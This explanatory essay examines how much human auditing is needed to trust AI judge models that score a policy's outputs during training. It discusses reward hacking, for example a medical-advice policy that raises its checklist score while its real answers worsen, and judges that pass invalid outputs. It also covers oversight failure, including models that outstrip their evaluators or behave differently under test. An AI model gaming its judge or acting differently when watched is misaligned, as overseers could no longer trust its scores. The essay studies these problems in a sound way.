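# How much auditing of AI judge models would be enough to trust them

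## Why a judge model needs checking, and three answers to how much

In one stage of training, large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write answers, receive a score for each one, and are adjusted to make high-scoring answers more likely. Automatic checks can often score answers in mathematics and programming, but not medical advice, essays or most other things people ask for. Even a small training run produces hundreds of thousands of answers, far more than anyone would pay people to read. Developers therefore use another model to score them. This model is called the judge, and the model whose answers it scores is called the policy.

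A developer who works this way has to trust the judge. If its verdicts differ from what people value, training passes the difference on to the policy, so someone must check the judge. If another model does the checking, someone must check that model too. Researchers disagree about how much comparison with independent human judgment would be enough to make further checks unnecessary, and many don't address the question. *Judging the Judges* (2026), a study of judges that score against checklists, notes that earlier work in its field treats the training judge as a fixed implementation detail, usually a single model.

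### From human values to a score

Suppose a company wants a model to answer parents' health questions, and a parent writes that her baby has a fever. The older way to include human judgment in the score is to show people two answers to the same message and have them mark the one they prefer. A reward model, which is a judge that gives each answer a number, then learns to reproduce their choices. The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores a and b, and equals 1/(1 + e^−(a−b)). If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%, and if A scores two points higher, it is about 88%. Once the reward model fits the recorded choices, it can score every new answer about fevers without a person reading it.

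Training on AI feedback can replace most of the human choices with a model's judgments based on written principles. In *Constitutional AI*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had a model write two answers to a harmful request, then asked a language model, in a multiple-choice question, which answer better satisfied a stated principle. They trained a reward model on many such replies, mixed with human labels for helpfulness, and trained the policy against it. About ten principles replaced all human labels for harmfulness, whereas training on human preferences typically uses tens of thousands of labels.

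A prompted judge, which is a general-purpose language model given written scoring instructions, can also score the policy directly. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model reads a reference answer to a medical question and writes 7 to 20 weighted criteria. A new answer's reward can then be the share of the total weight it earns. For the feverish baby, one criterion might be that the answer makes clear when to go to hospital. Human judgment reaches the policy through a reference answer, a model that turns it into criteria, and usually another model that applies them.

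### What training does to a judge's mistakes

A judge audit measures how good the company's judge is by comparing its verdicts with ground truth, meaning verdicts supplied by careful people or a mechanical check. For training, the most important figure is the false-positive rate, the share of bad outputs that the judge accepts, because each acceptance rewards the policy for a bad output. High overall agreement can hide a high false-positive rate. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested judges on feedback about faulty computer programs and found that they often accepted more than 96% of valid outputs but typically rejected fewer than 25% of invalid ones. If 90% of outputs are valid, a judge with those two rates agrees with ground truth about 89% of the time, yet accepts three-quarters of the invalid outputs.

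In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared several candidate judges of medical answers, criterion by criterion. The best candidate they list wrongly granted credit in 4.4% of its verdicts, the cheaper GPT-4o-mini in 10.3%, and the worst in 37.1%. These appear to be shares of all verdicts, since they add up to 100% with the agreement and false-negative figures, so the false-positive rate among criteria that an answer really failed must be higher. The ground truth was a vote among three stronger models. Those models matched human graders about as well as human graders match each other, but the audit still relies on AI judges to check other AI judges.

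A judge's fixed error rate would be tolerable if the policy stayed the same. It becomes intolerable because of reward hacking, in which the policy learns to score well with the judge without doing what the judge was meant to reward. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a small model on a medical checklist that added up points for each criterion. The model's score on that kind of checklist rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physician-written criteria that were not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given the message "My baby has a fever," the trained model replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which required that the referral not get lost in verbose text. The checklist's scoring explains much of this, because a reminder to drink fluids can earn as many points as a correct decision about urgency and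 is far easier to produce. A model rather than clinicians gave both scores, but because it was the same model, leniency cannot easily explain the gap between them.

Such an error is systematic. It recurs in the same direction on the same kind of case, so averaging over more answers does not remove it. Mahmoud and colleagues found the same kind of error when judges graded single criteria. About a third of the wrong credits they collected went to answers that met only one half of a two-part requirement. With GPT-4o-mini as the medical judge, the share of newly earned credits that all three reference models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

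The extent of the problem depends on optimisation pressure, meaning how hard training pushes the policy towards high scores. Researchers often measure this pressure by KL divergence, which records how far the policy's outputs have moved from those of the starting model. It is the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the trained policy and its probability under the starting model, averaged over the answers that the trained policy writes. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and an unchanged policy has a divergence of zero. If the company does no training but draws n answers to the fever question and keeps the one that the judge scores highest, the divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n. This limit is about 1.8 nats for 16 answers and about 4.5 for 256. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives the 4.5 figure for its own experiments.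 At 4.5 nats, a typical chosen answer is about 90 times as likely as it was under the starting model.

When Wang and colleagues trained policies instead of only selecting answers, between 41% and 66% of the final gain in judged score did not show up in the scores of the stronger reward models they used as ground truth. On a panel of 64 questions in *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026), the harm from an uncorrected judge grew from 6% to 90% as the pressure setting rose from 1 to 8.

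### The regress

Bai and colleagues already noted that AI supervision depends on the supervisor's capability keeping pace with that of the model it supervises, and on the supervisor staying aligned with what people intend. The judge-alignment regress is the objection that nobody can establish the supervisor's alignment by adding more models. Its premises are as follows.

1. Training on a judge's verdicts makes the policy produce what the judge scores highly, including where those verdicts depart from human values.
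2. A developer therefore has grounds to trust the policy only with grounds to trust the judge, on the kinds of output that the policy will come to produce.
3. The judge is itself a trained model, so trust in it needs evidence, and its own verdicts cannot be that evidence.
4. Evidence about the judge has to come from an evaluator that can tell its right verdicts from its wrong ones.
5. People are too few to evaluate every verdict and, on some tasks, not skilled enough, so sooner or later the evaluator is another model.
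6. That model is a judge as well, and premises 2 to 5 apply to it.

Adding judges by itself therefore never gives grounds to trust the policy. The company's medical judge may still be perfectly sound, even if nobody can show it.

Premise 5 combines a shortage of people with a shortage of skill, and *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) helps to distinguish them. Delegating to a judge makes a large number of evaluations manageable. It does not help a principal who lacks the ground truth, whether because the work is beyond human understanding or because a firm has no time or money for a panel of human judges. In the second case, the firm can still get ground truth for some answers. It can have doctors grade a small random share of the fever answers (a spot check) and consider what can be inferred from the result about the rest. A spot check is impossible when the work is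 beyond human understanding, because nobody can grade even a sample.

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, gives a more abstract version, describing each evaluator by the distinctions it can draw. A judge that cannot tell an answer that opens with the emergency advice from one that buries it must give both the same verdict. Finding out what a judge fails to distinguish requires a sharper evaluator, which has limits of its own, and Mahran applies this to human evaluators as much as to models. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) argues that the justification is circular rather than a chain, because model judgments justify judgments of the same nature, and that no calibration of the judge can fix this. The argument is hard to fault for judges that only other models have checked, but less convincing where the calibration uses doctors' verdicts or patients' outcomes,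 since these are not model judgments.

### Where the regress could stop

Most proposals end the chain in one of three ways: people check one layer directly, errors shrink from one layer to the next, or the judge need only be good enough for its use. The optimistic induction argument draws on all three. In *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?* (2025), Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a former researcher at the safety organisations FAR.AI and Redwood Research, summarises it as using an aligned model X to help supervise and align model X+1. Like a mathematical induction, the argument has a first case to establish and a step to repeat.

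Josh Clymer's essay *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* (2025) develops the argument, starting with a system whose work people can still evaluate. That system aligns a slightly more capable successor, and the successor does the same, so no model has to oversee one far more capable than itself. Clymer imagines agents that developers can trust with research tasks that take a human expert 12 months, and asks how they could oversee an agent that handles 24-month tasks. Several of them could score it together, or they could hold an answer key that the stronger agent does not see, such as the known outcomes of old forecasting questions. The first system would need to follow instructions on research tasks like those in its training, but it would not need to be trustworthy with unlimited power. Its partial alignment would then produce fuller alignment in its successors.

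On this view, human data matters mostly at the start, and little of it may be needed. Garriga-Alonso argues that models pick up an understanding of human values from the text they first train on, so later training only has to steer them towards it. In the medical case, doctors would check the first judge closely, and that judge would help train and test a better one. By the tenth judge, doctors might never do the same kind of check.

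Each step has to reduce the error it inherits, or errors build up along the chain. Suppose each judge keeps a fraction r of its predecessor's error and adds a new error d. If r is one half and d is one percentage point, the error settles at two points however long the chain becomes. If r is one, the error rises by ten points over ten generations and keeps growing. Clymer gives reasons to expect improvement, chiefly that the labour available for oversight grows along with capability, but does not measure r or d.

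Readers of the essay objected that its argument is circular. One wrote that a developer can test automatically whether a model has tampered with a programming task, but nobody has a comparable way to tell whether a proposed change to an AI makes it more obedient or merely better at evading oversight. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* the essay responds to, hold that a merely human-level AI could not solve the problem, and that one able to solve it would be too dangerous to trust beforehand. Clymer replies that agents trustworthy on one-year research tasks would be enough, and that thousands of them could work together. A reader of a similar argument by Jan Leike of Anthropic raised an objection that bears directly on r. The reader argued that closely related models make the same subtle mistakes, so a chain of them lacks the independent critics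 who correct errors in human science.

"Breaking the regress" can also mean either showing that the judge is aligned, which gives the company positive grounds for relying on its verdicts, or limiting the harm if it is not. A company could concede that its judge passes some dangerous answers about fever and still argue that the harm is limited because a nurse reads every reply before it goes out. To support that argument, the company needs evidence about the nurse and comparatively little about the judge's values.

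*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that, under its assumptions, making a fixed objective over outcomes safe for a highly capable agent would take a prohibitive amount of information, whether from human feedback or a written constitution. Under the same assumptions, limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe without that information, and even yields valuable results. A safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe in a stated deployment, could in principle rest on showing either that the objective is safe or that the agent's capability is suitably limited.

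### Before training, during training, and in the reward

How much a given number of human checks helps depends on when they are made and what is done with the results. Auditing the judge once, before training, on answers from the starting model takes the least work. Mahmoud and colleagues compared candidate judges this way, and the comparison separated good judges from bad ones. But such an audit only samples answers the policy gives before training can push it to exploit the judge. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, labels on the starting model's outputs removed almost none of the harm at any level of optimisation pressure, whereas labels chosen with the optimised policy in mind removed about half.

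Auditing during training, on the policy's current outputs, can also mislead. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, consider a judge that checks one component of success while the audit measures it against success as a whole. Suppose one part of the medical judge checks only for emergency advice, but a good answer also needs the right dose of medicine. Early in training, many failures lack the advice, and the check catches them. Once the policy always includes the advice, every remaining failure is a wrong dose, which the check was never meant to detect.

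The audit statistic here is the chance that the judge scores a random success above a random failure, so one half amounts to guessing. For a perfect component it equals 1 − q/2, where q is the share of failures that already satisfy the component, and it falls towards one half as the policy improves. On a set of school mathematics problems, the statistic for a component that checked answer format fell from 0.92 to 0.51 while the policy's success rate doubled, even though the component still recognised wrongly formatted answers almost perfectly. Retraining the component on fresh outputs in response could do real damage, since those outputs contain few of the failures it is meant to catch. Keeping old failures in the data prevented this damage in the experiments. The result does not extend to audits that test each component on its own failures.

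Checks can also change the reward. Wang and colleagues audit each output with some probability. Unaudited outputs keep the judge's score, while audited outputs receive the true score, minus a penalty if the judge overrated them by more than a set tolerance. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Audit Where Hacks Pay* that this involves two separate decisions: which outputs to audit, and what reward to give when an audit finds cheating. According to *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), coverage and strength limit how well such corrections work. If a company's doctors review one fever answer in fifty and only file the results, the company has measured its judge's errors, but the policy continues to train on rewards that contain them.

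### Three answers to how much

One answer is that auditing must grow with optimisation pressure and with the stakes. Its clearest theoretical basis is *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), which finds that the KL divergence a developer can usefully allow grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, so each extra nat of pressure requires roughly 2.7 times as many comparisons. Marklund and colleagues' result about prohibitive amounts of information also supports this answer. The stakes matter because a deployment that can tolerate fewer errors needs more checks to show that it meets the standard. According to *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026), an article on the news site Transformer, the AI professor Stuart Russell has said that companies would have to make their systems millions of times safer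 to match the risk levels people accept from nuclear reactors. This answer assumes that human information about some outputs is of little use for judging the new ones that optimisation finds. Aouad and colleagues build this assumption into their model by making the true value of each response independent of all others. Their comparisons also train a judge rather than audit one, so applying the result to audits requires a further argument.

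Others think occasional checks are enough as long as failures can be corrected. Garriga-Alonso, quoted in Transformer, writes that alignment is easier than expected because "we can fail at it many times and still be OK". Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, argued in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) that developers can adjust their safeguards step by step as models improve, and that the goal is a trusted automated researcher whose work people can still read. In the best measure of alignment he reports, one model tries to provoke misbehaviour in another and a separate judge model evaluates what happens, so the checks themselves depend on a judge. Relying on occasional checks assumes that people will notice failures and can fix them before they do lasting damage. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano makes this assumption precise with his low-stakes setting, in which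 no small number of decisions can do serious harm before the system is retrained. Yudkowsky rejects the assumption for advanced AI, arguing that there may be too little time to iterate.

The most pessimistic answer is that no amount of human auditing is enough once models surpass the people who evaluate them. Mahran argues formally that a model that can draw every distinction its evaluator draws, and more, can present itself as the evaluator's equal, so a pass establishes a minimum for its abilities but not how far they extend beyond that. Yudkowsky and Soares reach a similar conclusion from the danger of trusting such a system at all. Several more hopeful researchers accept part of the diagnosis. Leike concedes that many current methods will not work in the same way once people no longer understand what models do on many tasks. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, told Transformer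 that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" when models are far beyond human level. He also said that the basic methods of scalable oversight, which are meant to let people supervise work they cannot evaluate unaided, had done better than he expected. The pessimistic answer rests on the assumption that no such method, including debate between models, can turn limited human judgment into a reliable check on superior work. If a medical model recommended a treatment for reasons that no doctor could follow, a larger panel of doctors could measure more precisely how often the model agrees with doctors, but this would not establish whether the treatment is right.

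## What a random sample of human checks can prove

Suppose the company with the medical judge draws 300 answers at random from those the judge has accepted, and its doctors find nothing wrong with any of them. This result is evidence against a high failure rate, but it doesn't show that the judge makes no serious mistakes. A judge that lets through one dangerous answer in every thousand would pass the same test about 74% of the time, so the result barely counts against a failure rate that low.

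Let p be the share of accepted answers that are bad. A random check finds nothing wrong with probability 1 − p, so n independent checks all find nothing wrong with probability (1 − p)^n. Statisticians conventionally reject any p that would make a clean sample less likely than 5%. The largest p that remains solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. Since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, p is about 3/n. This 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n clean random checks is called the rule of three.

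The table applies the rule to a service whose judge accepts a million answers a day, with doctors who need five minutes for each answer they grade.

| Clean checks | Upper bound on failure rate | Bad answers a day still possible | Doctors' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | 25 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 250 hours |
| 3 million | one in a million | 1 | 250,000 hours, or about 125 working years |

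Each tenfold gain in assurance requires ten times as many checks, however good the judge is. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces bounds from zero failures back to 1934, and cites Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 work to support the claim that showing that a failure probability is very small takes very many trials. Drug regulators rely on the same rule. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, when a trial of n patients records no case of a given side effect, 3/n serves as the upper limit on its risk.

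If the sample contains a failure, many more checks are needed to support the same bound. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests control policies in simulation, reports that showing a failure rate of at most 5% with 90% confidence takes 45 trials if none fails and 77 if one does. For the medical judge, showing a rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence takes 299 checks with no failures or about 473 with one. The company cannot keep sampling after a failure until the figures look good, because these bounds are valid only if it fixed the sample size in advance.

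Which answers the doctors sample also determines which error rate the checks bound. The 300 checks above bound the share of accepted answers that are bad. To bound the judge's false-positive rate (the share of bad answers it accepts) at 1%, the company instead needs 300 bad answers, all of which the judge rejected. If one answer in ten is bad, finding 300 bad answers by random sampling takes about 3,000 checks.

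*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) expresses the same arithmetic as a change in the odds between two harm rates, one twice the other. A clean result on 520 test prompts, the size of the safety benchmark AdvBench, divides the odds of a 1% rate against a 0.5% rate by about 14. The same result multiplies the odds of a 0.1% rate against a 0.05% rate by 0.77, which is close to no evidence. Even 100,000 clean prompts cannot halve the odds of the higher rate if that rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000.

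Kaur proposes searching for failures instead of waiting for them to turn up. Suppose a probing campaign succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe system and 10% of the time against a safe one. A campaign that finds nothing then provides as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts at the 0.1% level. A company could therefore ask doctors to hunt for dangerous answers that the judge accepts. But to interpret the result, it would have to know how often the hunt succeeds against good and bad judges, which random sampling doesn't require.

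### What high agreement leaves out

Developers seldom validate a judge this way. Kim (2026) observes in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* that they typically collect expert ratings on a convenient set of cases, report the judge's agreement with them, and then rely on the judge alone, usually without justifying the sample size. *Edit Recommendation* (2026) is a fairly careful example. Its judge decides whether a predicted request to edit a text would lead to the same edit as the user's real request. A human annotator who could not see the judge's verdicts agreed with it on 93 of 100 pairs. Agreement was 95% when the judge's three votes were unanimous and 50% on the four pairs where they split.

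The paper treats these figures as confirmation that the judge is valid. That may be fair for an average over many pairs, but seven disagreements in a hundred are compatible with a true disagreement rate of about 13%. Four split votes also give almost no evidence of how the judge handles contested cases.

Agreement is least informative when failures are rare. If 99.9% of the fever answers are safe, a judge that accepts everything agrees with the doctors 99.9% of the time and catches none of the dangerous ones. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) found a real case in robotics. Four sets of robot skills all succeeded in 96–97% of 300 new trials, but the share that ended in a safety abort was close to zero for one set, about 1% for another, and 3–4% for the other two. In an earlier exam of 100 trials, the four sets had 1, 1, 4 and 2 aborts, too few to tell the first two apart. A skill that aborts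 1% of the time has a 37% chance of passing a test that allows no aborts in 100 trials.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) show in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge agreeing with ground truth on a share r of cases can also misstate a model's average score by as much as 1 − r in either direction. At 85% agreement, the judge could put two models in the wrong order if their true scores differ by less than 30 points. Leading models usually differ by only a few points, so without further assumptions the judge would need more than 99% agreement on every one of them to guarantee the right order. In an extreme case, every model answers correctly everything the judge does, plus some questions the judge gets wrong. The judge then marks each model down for its extra correct answers, which exactly reverses the ranking.

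Actual judges do better than the worst case, but not reliably. *Judging the Judges*, a 2025 paper by Thakur and colleagues (not the 2026 study of checklists with the same title), compared thirteen judges on answers from nine models. Even the best judges' scores differed from human scores by up to 5 points, and judges with high agreement could still assign very different scores.

### Correcting the average with a few human labels

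A small sample of human checks can measure how far off a judge's average is. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) recommends accepting that judges are biased and correcting for it, whereas most earlier work tried to build better judges. Prediction-powered inference combines many verdicts from the judge with a few trusted human ones.

Say the judge has scored 10,000 fever answers and accepted 9,000 of them, or 90%. Doctors grade a random 200.

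1. On those 200, the judge accepted 184 and the doctors accepted 168. They disagreed on 24: the judge accepted 20 answers that the doctors rejected, and rejected 4 that the doctors accepted.
2. The judge's net overcount in the sample is 20 − 4 = 16 answers, or 8 percentage points.
3. Subtracting the 8 points from the judge's overall 90% gives a corrected estimate of 82%.

The doctors' own average on the sample was 84%. The corrected figure is lower because the sample happened to be slightly easier than the full set of answers. The judge's verdicts show this difference, since the judge accepted 92% of the sample but 90% of all the answers.

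Without the doctors, the company would report 90%, plus or minus about 0.6 points. That figure is wrong, and judging another million answers would only narrow the margin around it. The doctors' labels alone give 84%, plus or minus 5.1 points, and the corrected estimate is 82%, plus or minus 4.7. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that the corrected estimate is unbiased at any sample size. The estimate's variance is the variance of the judge's verdicts divided by the number of answers judged, plus the variance of the judge's errors divided by the number of human labels. The first part is tiny here, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 200 labels.

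Kim uses a more general version, called a doubly robust estimator, which also works when some answers are more likely than others to go to a doctor. It starts with the judge's verdict, or a prediction based on it, for every answer. For each answer a doctor has graded, it adds the difference between the doctor's verdict and the prediction, divided by the answer's probability of being selected. In the example, each answer had a 2% chance, so each disagreement counts 50 times. Starting from the 9,000 answers the judge accepted, we subtract 1,000 for the 20 wrongly accepted answers and add 200 for the 4 wrongly rejected ones. The result is 8,200 out of 10,000, or 82% again.

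The estimate is called doubly robust because it is valid if either the prediction model or the selection probabilities are correct. In most applications researchers have to guess at both, but a company that draws its own random sample knows the probabilities exactly, so its estimate is valid however bad the prediction model is.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) makes the correction differently, by building the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates into the estimate, and it can let those rates vary between kinds of output. All these methods correct the average but not the individual verdicts. The judge had accepted 20 of the 32 sampled answers that the doctors rejected, so training on its verdicts would still reward more than half of the bad answers.

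### How many labels a judge can save

In the example, the judge's 10,000 verdicts reduced the margin of error only from 5.1 points to 4.7. A weighted version of the correction, which relies on the judge only to the extent that its verdicts correlate with the doctors', reduced it to about 4.5. Without the judge, reaching that margin would take roughly 257 labels instead of 200.

Dorner and colleagues prove that such modest savings are normal. They measure the saving by a sample efficiency factor, the number by which the judge effectively multiplies the human labels. This factor cannot exceed 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and ground truth on the outputs of the model under evaluation. Their main theorem shows that if the judge's agreement with ground truth is at least one half but no higher than the evaluated model's true score, then ρ² is at most one half.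 In that case the judge can at most double the effective number of human labels, however many verdicts it gives.

If a model answers 90% of questions correctly and the judge grades at most 90% of its answers correctly, the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model. The judge's verdicts then contain too little information about which answers are wrong.

The proof applies when scores are right-or-wrong, sampling is uniformly random, and the estimator is unbiased and ignores the content of individual prompts. A second result extends the limit to graded scores for the weighted correction described above. In tests on MMLU (a multiple-choice exam) and MT-Bench (a set of chatbot comparisons), the factor with right-or-wrong verdicts exceeded two only when the strongest models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

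The limit is higher when judging an answer is easier than producing one. If the judge makes only half as many mistakes as the model it evaluates, the limit rises to four. In the fever example, the judge agreed with the doctors on 88% of answers and the true score was about 84%, so the theorem did not apply, but the factor was still only about 1.3. The theorem does cover the case that matters most for the regress, in which a new model is at least as capable as the judge that checks it.

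### Audit designs from 2026

Kim's paper, published in May, uses the variance formula to plan how many human ratings an audit needs. An investigator first works out how many would be enough without a judge, and then how many are enough with one. Suppose 200 would be enough without a judge and ρ² is 0.7. With 2,000 judged cases, 65 human ratings give the same precision. With unlimited judged cases, the requirement falls only to 200 × (1 − 0.7) = 60. A weak judge helps little. If ρ² is 0.1 and 100 human ratings would be enough without a judge, the investigator still needs 95 with 200 judged cases and 92 with 400.

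These figures are calculated from the formula, not measured in a trial with real raters, and they depend on a ρ² that the investigator must estimate from a pilot study. Kim warns that an optimistic pilot leads to too few reviews. Dorner and colleagues' theorem also limits ρ² to 0.5 when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. At that value, Kim's formula gives about 105 reviews, instead of the 65 needed at 0.7.

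Kim also shows how to divide the reviews when the judge is better at some tasks than others. With 500 cases where ρ² is 0.8 and 500 where it is 0.3, the smallest design that matches 200 ratings has 33 reviews of the first group and 61 of the second. Targeting reviews this way saves up to 12.9% compared with sampling everything at the same rate when the judge's quality differs sharply between groups, and barely 2% when the difference is moderate. Unell, Dullerud and colleagues, in *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges*, report a larger gain on a related problem. By choosing which cases people label, they measured judge–human agreement up to 41% more precisely than with random selection.

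*AURA* (Zhang, Hung and colleagues, June 2026) presents a method meant to correct individual verdicts. The method starts with a judge's choices between pairs of answers and a small set of pairs that people have verified. It estimates how likely each choice is to match human preference, using the verified pairs as evidence about similar unverified ones. It then sends some of the uncertain pairs to people and repeats the process until the estimates settle. On coding questions with GPT-5.4 as the judge, accuracy rose from 63.9% to 67.2% with about 101 human labels, while standard classifiers trained on 590 labels did worse than the unaided judge. With a small Qwen model as the judge, accuracy rose from 53.7% to 77.7% with about 279 labels, while the best standard classifier reached 59.2% with 1,777.

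The savings are large, but the paper's convergence theorem proves only that the repeated updates settle, not that they settle on what people prefer. With another judge, switching off the step that passes evidence between similar pairs lowered accuracy from 66.9% to 53.4%, below the starting accuracy of 63.6%. Anyone who trains on the repaired verdicts is trusting a second learned model, and would need a fresh random sample of human labels to measure how good it is.

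*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, November 2026) gives the strongest guarantee. Cases arrive one at a time, and one or more cheap AI judges score each one. The method then sets a probability that a person will also label the case, and a random draw decides whether they do. The probability is higher where past labels suggest that human verdicts are hard to predict, but never falls below a fixed minimum. As in the doubly robust estimator, the method weights each human label by the inverse of its probability of selection.

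The method updates an interval for the true average after every case. For each candidate value, it tracks an imaginary gambler who bets against that value, and it discards the value if the gambler ever multiplies the stake by 20. Bets against the true average are fair, so the chance of ever discarding it is at most 5%. This guarantee is "anytime-valid", meaning it covers all moments at once, so an auditor may look at the results daily and stop as soon as the interval is narrow enough. The rule of three does not allow this.

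Gao and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 simulated cases at several audit rates, with 500 repetitions. The table compares the average width of the method's conventional 95% interval, computed once at the end, with the width from uniform auditing with the standard correction.

| Audit rate | Human labels (nominal) | Width, adaptive auditing | Width, uniform auditing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 7.0 points | 7.4 points |
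| 10% | 1,000 | 4.9 points | 5.2 points |
| 15% | 1,500 | 3.9 points | 4.2 points |

The intervals contained the true value in about 95% of repetitions at each rate. Tripling the number of labels narrowed the intervals by a little less than half, because their width shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. Adaptive selection helps little here, though it helps more when the auditor can stop early. Sending people the cases on which the judges disagreed worked much worse than choosing cases at random.

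A real judge audit also used the method to measure how often DeepSeek-V4-Pro agrees with human preferences in 10,000 chatbot comparisons, which was about 62% of the time. The method needed about 870 human labels to reach an interval 10 percentage points wide, while the best competing method needed about 1,100. To reach an interval 7 points wide, the method needed about 1,970.

The paper's most important result for the regress came from tests that deliberately made the simulated judges worse. In one test every judge was too generous, in another the correlation between the judges' errors rose from about 0.16 to 0.82, and in a third all the judges failed together on about 8% of cases. The intervals remained valid each time because, in the paper's words, "validity relies on the randomized audits rather than on the accuracy of the judges". Poor judges only widen the intervals, so the auditor needs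 more labels to reach the same precision.

A random sample of human checks ends the regress of models checking models when the goal is to measure an average. Further models were needed only to evaluate every verdict, and a sample makes that unnecessary. The company can learn how good its answers are on average, or how often its judge is right, to within a few points without trusting any model. That is still far less precise than a bound of one in a million.

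### What the human labels have to get right

All these guarantees hold only if the human labels are correct, the sampled cases resemble the ones that matter, and nothing is optimising against the judge. Gao and colleagues state that they assume noise-free labels and a population that does not change. Kim calls it a pragmatic choice to treat human judgment as the gold standard, and adds that the method does not address unreliable raters.

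People often disagree about the right label. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) classified how chatbots respond when a user disputes something they have said. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Two experts reached 0.54 with each other on what became of the disputed claim, and the judge reached 0.52 with one of them. By that measure, the judge is about as good as a second expert. But when experts differ this much, more labels of the same kind cannot show whether the judge or the human is right in a given case. *EuroExec* (2026), which had experts assess models on executive decisions, acknowledges that another group of evaluators would have produced different numbers.

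Label errors do most damage when failures are rare. If the doctors overlook a third of dangerous answers, 300 clean checks support a bound of 1.5% instead of 1%. If they also wrongly flag one good answer in 200, they would raise about 15 false alarms in 3,000 checks of a perfect judge, and a clean sample would be practically impossible. Rechecking the 15 flagged answers would take little time, but to find the dangerous answers that the doctors missed, someone would have to reread the other 2,985. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* makes the corresponding point about drugs, that people should ask how thoroughly a study looked for harms before they take comfort from its recording none.

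A second doctor helps only if the two make different mistakes. If each independently misses a third of dangerous answers, both miss one in nine. But if both learned the same outdated advice about fever, the second won't catch the mistakes it causes the first to make. A large sample averages out random disagreement but not a shared bias. If doctors tend to accept confident answers too readily, the corrected average will measure what doctors accept rather than what is correct, and a judge trained on their preferences may agree with them because it learned the same bias. Zhang and colleagues also note that annotators weigh accuracy, completeness and style differently, so some disagreements have no single correct resolution.

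If a model supplies the labels, those labels need checking too. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), human experts scored 15 of 54 sets of code, and a model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39. The paper calls this a real weakness, since most of its agreement figures compare one model with another. Cheap human labels can have the same problem. Dorner and colleagues point out that their limit applies to any biased evaluator, including poorly instructed crowdworkers, whose verdicts also need correcting against better ones.

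Even with perfect labels, the results apply only to the population that the sample came from. If 2% of the messages concern babies under three months, 3,000 random checks will include about 60 of them. Finding no errors in those 60 supports an upper bound of only 5% on the error rate for this group, in which a mistake about fever may be most dangerous. To lower that bound to 1%, the company needs 300 error-free checks on messages about these babies. A new version of the model also needs a new sample, and *EuroExec* warns that this becomes harder as an organisation loses access to the experts it first used.

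The rule of three and the corrected average both treat the judge's errors as a fixed feature of the cases. This remaining condition fails as soon as the company uses the judge to train the policy. Kaur raises a related worry, that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. The company can guard against this by choosing which answers to audit only after the policy has written them, so that nothing in the message reveals the audit. The resulting average is valid for the answers the policy is writing now, but it starts to go out of date with the next round of training.

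## How much human data strong optimisation demands: the theory

A judge can score almost all of the policy's current answers correctly and still be a poor guide for training, because training shifts the policy towards the answers the judge scores highest. Some of these answers score highly because they are good, and others because the judge overrates them.

Suppose the medical judge correctly scores 999 in every 1,000 of the starting model's fever answers, but gives the remaining one a higher score than any good answer. The company draws several answers to each message and keeps the one with the highest score. The table shows how often the company keeps an overrated answer.

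| Answers drawn | KL divergence (at most) | Chance of keeping an overrated answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 nats | 0.1% |
| 16 | 1.8 nats | 1.6% |
| 256 | 4.5 nats | 23% |
| 4,096 | 7.3 nats | 98% |

The judge is equally accurate in every row, and a spot check of 300 of the starting model's answers would probably miss the flaw.

### Why high scores attract errors

Most errors are less extreme than this. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes a mild case, in which a score is the answer's true value plus an unrelated random error. If value and error are both normally distributed, choosing high scores selects for each in proportion to its variance. With equal variances, an answer that scores four points above average is on average only two points better. Harder selection still improves the answers, but only half as much as it raises the scores.

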